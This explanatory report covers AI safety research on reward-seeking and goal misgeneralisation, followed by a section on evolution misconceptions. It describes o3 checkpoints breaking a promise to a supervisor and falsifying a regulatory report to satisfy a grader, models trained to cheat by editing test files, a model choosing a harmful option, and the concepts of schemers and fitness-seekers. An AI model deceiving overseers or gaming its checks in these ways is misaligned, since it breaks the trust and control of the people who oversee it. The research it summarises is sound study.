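The preferences concerned three harmless choices of programming style: list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) or ordinary loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops when one occurs.

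Teaching a model only that the grader likes comprehensions would not have been enough, because a model that then began to use them might have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that a fictional European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and switched to comprehensions.

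They therefore set the grader against a second party and trained two copies of each model on opposite facts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature *f*, such as comprehensions, and the other party prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the other party does not) − (rate of *f* when the other party prefers *f* and the grader does not)

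If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near 0, and one that favoured the other party would have a negative gap. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it largely cancels out of the gap.

Percentages are a poor scale near 0 and 100, where they can't fall or rise much further, so for most comparisons the researchers converted each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. In this example the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.4/0.6), or about 2.6.

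### The gap grew over an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues measured four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, the fictional European law. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

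From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the average gap across all tasks grew for each of the three pairs that included the grader, but changed comparatively little for the other three. This counts against the simple alternative explanation that later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents. If that were so, the effect of users' or leaders' preferences should have grown too.

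The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. On longer programming exercises and on tasks with an ethical dilemma, some of the grader's gaps grew and others did not. The researchers do not know why, but the models may have recalled the invented facts less often in those settings.

The promise task was also the main test of honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming job, but to get the necessary access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish the job only by breaking its promise. The researchers wrote new documents for this test, stating either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

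| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend more on what the grader rewarded, rather than simply making the model less honest. After seeing documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one. The late checkpoint's rate had also been close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so most of the change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. The checkpoint may already have expected the grader to reward finished work.

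In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled a document about the leadership's demand for honesty. It considered reporting that it could not complete the task, but reasoned that the grader would run the tests and mark this as a failure. It then decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, they again found a small gap early in training and a large one late.

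### Does the gap measure what it should?

A measure like this could point to the grader for any model. To check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the gap favoured the intended party for all three versions. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers put this down to weak training of that version. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training shifted it towards users without fully reversing the preference.

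Two further models came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which had used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to make them cheat by editing the test files. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b showed a mean gap of 33 points in the grader's favour, and the cheating version showed 86. For Kimi K2.5, another model with published weights, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the Kimi model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

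This result connects two of the behaviours in the earlier table. Redwood had trained the models for specification gaming, and the documents never mentioned the test files, yet the cheating models also became more responsive to the grader's preference about loops. A narrow habit of editing tests would not produce that effect. But this responsiveness rose only modestly in Kimi K2.5, which suggests that a model can learn to cheat without much general reward-seeking.

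The study's results may generalise only so far. The growth during training was seen in a single run of one model family. Each reported rate comes from one fine-tuned copy, although when the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe, the final rates were within 4 points of each other. They also had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a gap near 0 in a new model might only mean that the method failed.

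Højmark and colleagues cite related findings from Anthropic on other models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it did not mention in its written reasoning. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A model can be aware of a grader without siding with it, but the second finding suggests that this awareness helped the model earn reward.

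### When reward-seeking should win

If a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can earn the same reward, reward alone may not determine which one training produces. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a model that starts with a mixture of an ineffective way of thinking and two effective ones, aligned and misaligned, which succeed equally often in training. Policy-gradient updates are larger for options that the model already uses often, so whichever effective one is more common at the start takes over. Runs with different starting mixtures looked identical in training and differed only in new situations.

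A rare way of thinking therefore needs some advantage if it is to win. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from 2026, sets out what could give reward-seeking that advantage. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it does not. Let *p* be the share of reward-seeking attempts, *s* their average reward, and *l* the average reward of the rest, which the post calls "local skill" because it consists of habits suited to one kind of task. Then

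expected reward = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

Each of these three numbers lies between 0 and 1 and, like the probability of A in the earlier two-action example, depends on a logit that training moves. Applying the policy-gradient rule gives the speed at which each logit changes:

- logit of *p*: *a* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*s* − *l*)
- logit of *s*: *b* × *p* × *s*(1 − *s*)
- logit of *l*: *c* × (1 − *p*) × *l*(1 − *l*)

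The constants *a*, *b* and *c* express how easily the model learns each thing. In the first line, reward-seeking spreads when it scores better than local skill, but very slowly while it is rare. In the third, local skill improves quickly while most attempts rely on it. So if *l* catches up with *s* before *p* has grown, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

Training on a variety of tasks can change the outcome. Suppose there are *N* equally difficult kinds of task. If a greater tendency to think about reward in one kind carries over fully to all the others, and local skill does not carry over at all, then the first speed is *N* times as large and the third is unchanged.

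Take a case with invented numbers. Reward-seeking attempts always succeed (*s* = 1 throughout), other attempts succeed half the time at first (*l* = 0.5), and reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts. With *a* and *c* set to 1, converting the logit speeds into speeds for *p* and *l*, dividing one by the other and integrating gives

F(*p*) − F(0.01) = *N* × (F(*l*) − F(0.5)), where F(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) − 1/*x*

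| Kinds of task | Local skill has reached | Share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.06% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.65 | 99% |

With one kind of task, ordinary attempts become almost perfect and reward-seeking barely spreads. With 100 kinds, reward-seeking takes over while ordinary attempts still fail a third of the time. If reward-seeking started at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, about 980 kinds of task would be needed for it to reach half of all attempts at the same level of local skill. So a starting share ten times smaller requires roughly ten times as many kinds of task. *Physics of RL* reports a similar relationship, nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, and similar behaviour in simulations where the tasks differ from one another.

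Reward-seeking can win out even if the model starts out no better at it than at the alternatives, as long as the model improves at it fast enough. This could happen, for instance, if what the model learns about one grader helps with the next. But if local skills carried over better than reward-seeking did, more variety in training could work against reward-seeking.

The post calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that attempts divide sharply into two types and that the two skills are not linked. A reader pointed out that the model includes no penalty for learning a skill, and that a skill such as arithmetic can be useful across many tasks without being reward-seeking. The post proposes experiments on small language models to measure these quantities. Until someone measures them in a real training run, the toy model is only a possible explanation of the growth in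 o3.

### Reward as an end or as a means

Training a model with reward does not imply that the model wants reward. The first lever-pulling network had earned all the reward available in training, yet it kept pulling the same lever after that lever stopped giving reward. The belief that a model wants reward can still be partly right about a particular model. The late o3 checkpoint often did what it believed the grader rewarded rather than what it believed its developers wanted, and it did so more than the early checkpoint.

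This evidence still falls short of Turner's test. In the promise task, the reward came with the finished program, so the checkpoint never had to choose between them. In the tests of style, the code could work equally well either way. The choice of 4 as an odd number comes closer, because the model failed the user's request to satisfy a grader, but it is a single example that the researchers selected. Turner's prediction also requires interference with the reward signal, which none of these cases involved.

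The grader gap also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining that would change its other goals. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking, since both do what they believe the grader rewards as long as a grader is present. The difference would matter once the grader could no longer affect the model, because the second kind would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

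If a model already reasons a great deal about reward, it is difficult to find out whether it wants reward by asking it, even under conditions designed to encourage honest answers. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, almost any question on the subject led such a model to speculate at length about what the questioners wanted it to believe about their aims. The resulting reasoning could be interpreted in almost any way.

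## Does a model pursue the goal it was selected on?

The experiments on o3 tested whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader. The belief that a model pursues the goal it was selected on is broader, because people apply it to anything that earned a model its reward, such as a clean floor, a finished program or a correct prediction. A distinction from the philosophy of biology helps show where this belief goes wrong.

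### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the distinction with his young son's toy, in a 1984 passage that the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. When someone shakes the cylinder, balls of different sizes settle at different levels, and only the smallest reach the bottom. Balls of the same size happen to have the same colour, and the smallest are black. The black balls therefore end up at the bottom, but they get there because they are small. In Sober's terms, the toy selects *for* small balls, while there is selection *of* small balls and of black ones.

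According to Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection for a biological trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully there. Selection of a trait means only that organisms with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, according to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. For example, hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both traits spread, but there is selection only for pumping, because the noise didn't help the animals reproduce.

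Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this use of the distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They argued that if two traits always occur together, the theory of natural selection cannot determine which of them was selected for. A breeder can tell us which trait they meant to select, but nature has no intentions. Sober replied that selection for is a causal relation, and a mindless process can have causes. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that anyone can find out whether whisky or ice makes people tipsy by serving each separately. Sober pointed out that biologists do much the same when they disable one of two genes that always occur together and see how the organisms fare. Fodor had also conceded in an earlier paper that a sorting toy with round holes selects for round marbles and not for red ones, because of how the toy works. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature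 could not determine what is selected for in the same way.

In their reply to critics, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agreed that there is a fact about which trait causes success and that scientists can discover it, but denied that the general theory of natural selection supplies the answer. The two sides disagree about what a theory has to explain, but they agree on enough for thinking about training. Both accept that seeing which traits spread doesn't show which of them caused the success, and that the way to find out is to separate the traits.

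Developers, unlike biologists, can read the program that calculates the reward, so they often know exactly what training selected for. But this doesn't settle what goal the model pursues, just as selection for small balls in the toy does not make any ball try to be small. "Selection for" refers to the property of a model's behaviour that caused it to score well, and several different mechanisms inside the model could produce behaviour with that property.

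Sober's distinction may not be able to choose between those mechanisms. Artiga (2011) illustrates the reason with frogs in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at the right speed. Where frogs evolved, these things were usually flies, which were food. Some philosophers have used Sober's distinction to decide whether the frog's visual system represents flies, food or moving dark things. Artiga objects that the distinction separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, and all of these properties were causes. If the moving things had not been flies, or the flies had not been nutritious, frogs would probably have died out.

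### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) created the same ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent is a neural network that takes the screen's pixels as input. It starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

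Training selected for reaching the coin, but a policy that goes to the coin and a policy that goes right both reach it on every one of these levels. They earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either policy. Both were causally effective, like Artiga's candidates for what the frog represents.

The researchers then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin placed randomly somewhere the agent could reach. It generally ignored the coin and made its way competently to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only matched the intended one during training. The reward was correct. If developers had rewarded the agent for moving right, they would have chosen the wrong reward, and the agent would still have scored well on that reward in the test.

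An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so counting collected coins can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million training steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

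The agent could have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time went through and kept going right. The researchers also examined the critic, a second part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had given the two parts of the system different substitutes for the coin, going right for the agent and the wall for the critic.

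In another of their games, an agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In testing, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. A low score alone would not show this, because an agent that was lost would also score badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for the difference by counting the keys the agent carries. Its test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys can still collect things but is putting too much weight on keys.

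These results are early evidence from small networks that learned from scratch and had never read any text. Langosco and colleagues suggested that training tends to produce substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, much as people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. A language model could conceivably identify the intended goal more easily because of what it learned in pretraining.

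### Language models that choose option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with language models. They converted school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used 1,266 of them for reinforcement learning. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. In the control version, they shuffled the positions. Every answer rewarded as correct was correct, but a model trained on the first version could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They tested the models on 135 new problems with shuffled positions.

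After the control training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters answered about 67% of the test problems correctly and chose A 33% of the time. After training on problems whose answer was always A, it answered about 26% correctly, roughly chance, and chose A 99% of the time.

Some models still worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A, even when A was a different number. The table shows how often this kind of mismatch occurred, as judged by another language model. The last column is for models trained for 200 more steps with shuffled positions.

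| Model | Control training | Answer always A | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The exact rates depend on the measurement method. A simpler check, which extracted the final number from the reasoning, found a mismatch in only about 19% of the 3B model's answers. The mismatch became much more common in that model under both methods.

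The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although they were trained with the same rewards as the others. Size doesn't fully explain this, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose A in 94% of its test answers. Someone who knew only the reward could not have predicted which models would take the shortcut.

The habit also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5B model chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after the control training. The researchers also gave it a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when they moved it to B. The model was choosing the option for its position rather than its harmfulness, although this was only one prompt. Choosing A is a goal only in a weak sense, because the model achieves it with one fixed action.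 The agent in CoinRun had to get past different obstacles on each level, so it is a better example of competently pursuing a goal.

### How traits come along with reward

The mathematics of selection of is the same in training as in biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how much the average level of any trait changes in one training step, and it turned out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

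change in average trait level = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

Here *s* is how much of the trait a reply to a given prompt has, and ω is the reply's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to gain probability. For a trait that can be measured from the text alone, such as agreeing with a hint from the user, the training step doesn't change *s*, so the second term is zero.

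Suppose that 40% of a model's replies agree with the user's hint. A training step multiplies the probability of each of these replies by 1.15 and that of every other reply by 0.9. The covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.4 × 1.15 − 0.4 = 0.06, so agreement rises from 40% to 46%. The rise is the same whether the replies scored well because they agreed with the hint or because the hints were often right.

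Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes it in this way without the reward explicitly targeting it. In a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and action, they rewarded only quality. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with hints, varying how often the hints were right and rewarding only correct answers. The formula closely matched the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model.

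The formula needs each reply's probability after the training step, so it can account for a change but not predict it. It also describes a model's behavior, which may not be enough to identify the model's goal. For example, a model might agree with hints because it aims to please the user or because it treats the hints as evidence about the answer.

### Does a text predictor want to predict?

People also believe that a pretrained model pursues the goal it was selected on. They argue that because gradient descent shaped every weight in a base model to reduce prediction error, the model must want to predict the next token.

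Some philosophers hold a related but more defensible view, that a history of selection gives a thing a function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this to language models and argues that the function of a particular set of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses training history as something that could determine what counts as success for a model. Such a function provides a standard for judging whether something is working properly. A heart that stops pumping has failed by that standard, even though it has no desire to pump. Likewise, a base model can have the function of predicting text without steering towards low prediction error.

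Predicting text well and wanting low prediction error would lead to different behaviour when a model writes its own text. Suppose a text describes someone tossing a fair coin, and the next word will be "heads" or "tails". In pretraining, a network minimises its average loss by giving each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, whichever word comes next. When such a network generates text, it writes "heads" about half the time. A model that wanted low error would have a reason to avoid coin tosses and write something easy to predict, such as the same word over and over, for a loss close to zero.

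Pretraining gives a network no practice at steering towards text that is easy to predict, because people wrote the training text in advance and a prediction does not affect which word comes next. Two networks that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if one of them would steer towards easy text when given the chance, so low loss is not evidence that a network has low loss as a goal. Developers could produce something more like that goal by rewarding a model for how predictable its own writing is, but that would be a different kind of training.

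Pretraining produces whatever helps with prediction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites work on models that play the board game Othello. These models form an internal representation of the board to predict the next move. A model can have this representation without also representing its own loss.

### The behavioural selection model

The experiments with coins and option A each involved two or three candidate goals that the researchers had thought of in advance. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a more general, four-step way to predict which motivations training will leave in an AI system.

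1. Treat the system's decisions as the combined result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that make some actions more likely in some contexts. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change the system's behaviour a great deal.
2. Work out what each pattern makes the system do, and whether this behaviour causes the pattern to keep or gain influence. In reinforcement learning it does so mainly by earning reward.
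3. Do the same for motivations, which are patterns that favour whatever actions seem likely to bring about a certain outcome. A motivation fits the training well if pursuing its outcome also leads to being kept.
4. Adjust for priors, meaning everything apart from rewarded behaviour that makes one motivation more likely than another.

Suppose a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose also that one test is faulty, so a correct program fails it, and that the reward model doesn't detect when a program is written to pass the faulty test.

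| What the model pursues | What it does about the faulty test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The program that the user asked for | Writes a correct program and fails the test | Lower |
| Reward | Writes code that passes | Highest |
| A long-term aim that requires it to be deployed | Writes code that passes, so as to be kept | Highest |
| Passing tests and pleasing the reward model, as separate habits | Writes code that passes | Highest |

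The last three motivations differ greatly but fit the training equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up by Mallen, calls a model a fitness-seeker if it pursues its own influence after training or something that directly leads to that influence, such as reward. A model that pursues some consequence of that influence, such as the long-term aim in the table, is called a schemer.

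Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could reveal some of these differences. Developers put a model in an isolated environment, truthfully offer it control over its own training, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its present reward should accept, even if the developers then won't deploy it, while a model that wants influence after deployment should refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who train against the results may only teach the model not to believe it.

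#### Priors and starting points

The fourth step matters because the third step leaves ties. Pretraining is one source of priors. If a model never tries a certain way of cheating during reinforcement learning, no reward can strengthen it, so the model stays closer to what it learned from text. Simplicity may favour a single aim that applies to every task, since every task can then reinforce it. A schemer has to work out that getting reward serves its long-term aim. Redwood Research suggests that any part of this reasoning that training never uses might gradually disappear, leaving a model that pursues fitness directly.

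These considerations favor different conclusions, and the model doesn't quantify them. It is useful for explaining why several motivations remain possible, but much less so for predicting which one a given training run will produce.

Priors have measurable effects in simple cases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from something else, such as the design of the network or the way it learns.

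In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) chose their model's starting behaviour. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with a probability of about one half each. The model received multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. Alice answered those labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels.

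The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training had selected the higher-scoring of two existing ways of behaving, along with its refusals. The set-up is artificial, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary training.

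Alice earned more reward than Bob. If two policies earn equally much, the starting point can decide between them, as Geodesic's simulation of aligned and misaligned ways of thinking also found. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this for an idealised model that mixes fixed policies, each with its own logit. Training changes the logits as follows:

speed of change of a policy's logit = its share × (its average reward − average reward of the whole mixture)

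When two policies are equally good, the one with the larger share therefore gets the larger push. Suppose a useless policy that earns 0 has a share of 50%, and two perfect policies that earn 1 have shares of 30% and 20%. When the useless policy's share has fallen to 5%, the other two have about 70% and 25%. The larger of these was one and a half times the smaller at the start and is now nearly three times as large, although both policies always earned the same reward.

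#### Why the intended motivation can lose

In the coding example, the model that writes what the user asked for gets the lowest reward. The behavioural selection model implies that this will often happen, because few reward functions match the developers' intentions in every case. The intended motivation may still survive, because training stops long before behaviour is optimal and because the motivation may have a strong prior from pretraining and fine-tuning.

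Developers can also reduce the disadvantage of a model that follows instructions. They can correct the faulty test, or they can change the instructions, for example by telling the model during training to pass the tests by whatever means it can. Cheating on the test then no longer conflicts with the instructions, so a model that follows them earns the full reward. Researchers call this second approach inoculation prompting, and Redwood Research expects it to help aligned motivations fit the training almost as well as any other.

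### How far training narrows the possibilities

Training can still be evidence about a model's goals even though many different motivations fit the same training. One argument against this counts the possible goals. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a case in which there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every goal of another kind, which would seem to make scheming almost certain. But it points out that similar counts are misleading elsewhere. Most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, and most settings of a network's weights do not produce a working chatbot, yet engineers and gradient descent reliably find the rare ones that do.

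Selection this strong can find very unlikely candidates, but only if they score better than the others. Another million levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have discouraged the CoinRun agent from going right. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it in the test, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further.

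The training levels do not have to cover every situation the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere. But how much variety an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze where the target was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent improved, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

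Later training can also undo a mistaken goal in one setting and leave it in place in another. The 200 extra steps with shuffled answers almost eliminated the mismatch between reasoning and answer in the 3B Qwen model. The 1.5B model improved less. Two of its three copies still chose option A about 84% of the time on general-knowledge questions, which Mishra and colleagues had never used in training.

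## What do people get wrong about natural selection?

Sober's distinction and the Price equation both come from the study of evolution. Since the 1970s, education researchers have tested how well people understand natural selection, so there is far more evidence on misconceptions about evolution than on misconceptions about AI training.

### How natural selection works

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three principles, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*:

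1. Variation: members of a species differ in their bodies and behaviour.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
3. Differential reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

*Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* (Kampourakis, 2020) uses the example of brown and green beetles in a mostly brown habitat, where birds find the green ones more easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 of each and the birds eat 20 brown beetles and 30 green ones. If each survivor leaves two offspring of its own colour, the next generation has 60 brown beetles and 40 green. If the birds keep eating the same proportion of each colour, about 98% of the beetles will be brown after ten generations, even though no beetle has changed colour.

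New variants come from mutations, which are errors in copying DNA, and from the reshuffling of existing variants in reproduction. *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009), a review of how people misunderstand the process, stresses that mutations are undirected, meaning that whether a mutation would help an organism does not affect how likely it is to occur. Most mutations are neutral or harmful. Adaptation takes two steps. Variation arises without regard to its usefulness, and differences in survival and reproduction then affect which variants become more common. Only the first step is random in this sense, so it is also a mistake to think that adaptation happens by chance.

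Natural selection can change a population even when the differences in reproduction are small. If brown beetles left just 1% more offspring than green ones, the ratio of brown to green would grow by 1% each generation. Brown beetles would go from 1% of the population to half of it in about 460 generations.

### Five common errors

Many people believe that traits arise because organisms need them, but a need does not produce a mutation. One student quoted in *Are Humans Evolving?*, a paper about a classroom discussion, wrote, "When the human population needs to evolve to change to its surroundings, it will." If every beetle in a habitat were green and easy for birds to see, the beetles' need for camouflage would not change their color, and the birds would go on eating them. Gregory gives the example of antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria while the few that were already resistant survive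 and multiply. Many students think the drugs make bacteria resistant, and even a website of the US National Institutes of Health stated that microbes "evolve new mechanisms to resist the antimicrobials by changing their genetic structure".

People also wrongly think that organisms try to adapt. Another student in the same paper thought that human evolution was "due more to choice than to natural selection". According to Gregory, people attribute such intentions even to plants and single-celled organisms. The two errors often occur together, but a person can believe that a need produces a trait automatically, without anyone wishing for it.

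Some students avoid both errors but think that offspring inherit the effects of use and effort. They typically say that cave animals lost their eyes because they never used them. Darwin also attributed the loss "wholly to disuse", although he used natural selection to explain blindness in some burrowing rodents. Biologists now know that an animal's offspring can inherit only changes in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, not changes to the rest of its body.

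People also assume that a whole species changes together. "The beetles turned brown" is a reasonable summary of a change in the population, but people who make this error think it means that each beetle turned brown, or that all of them had browner young. The psychologist Andrew Shtulman calls this view transformationist. Gregory reports that Shtulman found people who held it cited need as a cause of change three times as often as people who understood that the proportions of traits in a population change. This makes sense because selection acts on differences between individuals, so people who overlook those differences need another explanation for the change.

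The last error is thinking that evolution has an aim. A student in *Are Humans Evolving?* wrote, "I doubt that the earth will allow humans to become different species," as if the earth controlled the process. Other versions of this error are that evolution always leads to improvement, or that organisms behave as they do for the long-term good of their species. Biologists' vocabulary may encourage such ideas. Darwin admitted in 1868 that the term "natural selection" seemed to imply conscious choice, but he expected readers to disregard this after "a little familiarity", which Gregory's review shows was too optimistic.

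### How common the errors are

Gregory tabulates about 40 studies of pupils, university students, teachers and museum visitors. The table below gives a selection.

| Participants | Published | Accurate understanding | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 first-year medical students, Australia | 1984 | 10% sound, 41% at least partial | Individuals change to adapt |
| 71 high-school teachers, Brazil | 2004 | Not reported | 41% suggested that individual organisms evolve |
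| 42 high-school and university students, US | 2006 | 22% on variation | 47% thought that the whole species transforms |
| 182 first-year biology students, US | 2007 | 3% adequate, before their course | Evolution has a goal; use and disuse; individuals change |
| 380 museum visitors, US | 2007 | 30% | Change in response to need |
| 100 pupils aged 14 to 15, Greece | 2008 | 2% explained adaptation by natural selection | 53% need, 16% use and disuse |
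| 167 trainee teachers, US | 2009 | About 25% on the origin of variation | 25% need, about 20% use and disuse |

The percentages in different rows can't be compared directly, because the researchers asked different questions and set different standards. The study of biology students counted only answers that combined several concepts correctly, which gives a much lower figure than counting any mention of selection. The same few errors recur across the studies, including among people who teach biology or are training to.

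One of the earliest studies in Gregory's table tested how readily students accept descriptions of organisms as acting on human-like intentions. In 1975, the science educator Jungwirth asked Israeli students to choose from several descriptions of adaptations. The share who chose only descriptions without such intentions was 9 to 12% in the ninth grade, 12 to 25% in the eleventh grade, and 33 to 49% among third-year university students of agricultural science. This was a strict criterion, because most students who chose an acceptable description also chose an anthropomorphic one and so were not counted.

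Jungwirth then asked 219 scientists, science education specialists, teachers and trainee teachers in Israel and Australia about descriptions meant for teaching high-school students. The trainee teachers barely objected to anthropomorphic wording or to teleological wording, which explains a thing by its purpose. The education specialists were the most likely to reject both.

In a more recent study, *STEM and Non-STEM Misconceptions About Evolution*, Archila, Restrepo and colleagues (2023) analysed questionnaires collected between 2017 and 2022 from 547 students at a private university in Bogotá, Colombia. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Each student completed the questionnaire once, in the first week of an introductory biology course, and marked each of 11 false statements as true or false.

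| Statement | Correctly marked false |
|---|---|
| Dinosaurs lived during the time of the early humans | 95.4% |
| Evolution is the same as natural selection | 83.5% |
| Evolution happens to individual organisms | 80.9% |
| Evolution only occurs over millions of years | 58.5% |
| Evolution involves individuals changing in order to adapt to their environment | 5.4% |

Two of these results are hard to reconcile. While 443 students denied that evolution happens to individual organisms, only 30 denied that it involves individuals changing to adapt. At least 413 students, three quarters of the total, must therefore have rejected the first statement and accepted the second. Some may have read "individuals changing" as a loose description of a changing population, or just recognised the familiar phrase "adapt to their environment". Only 5.4% of students rejected the second statement, which shows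 how attractive it is, but the share who accepted it probably overstates how many would explain evolution that way in their own words.

Archila and colleagues found no significant difference between STEM students and others. But for statistical reasons they compared the two groups on only six of the statements, which did not include the one about changing in order to adapt. So the study does not show whether a scientific education protects people from that error, the most common one.

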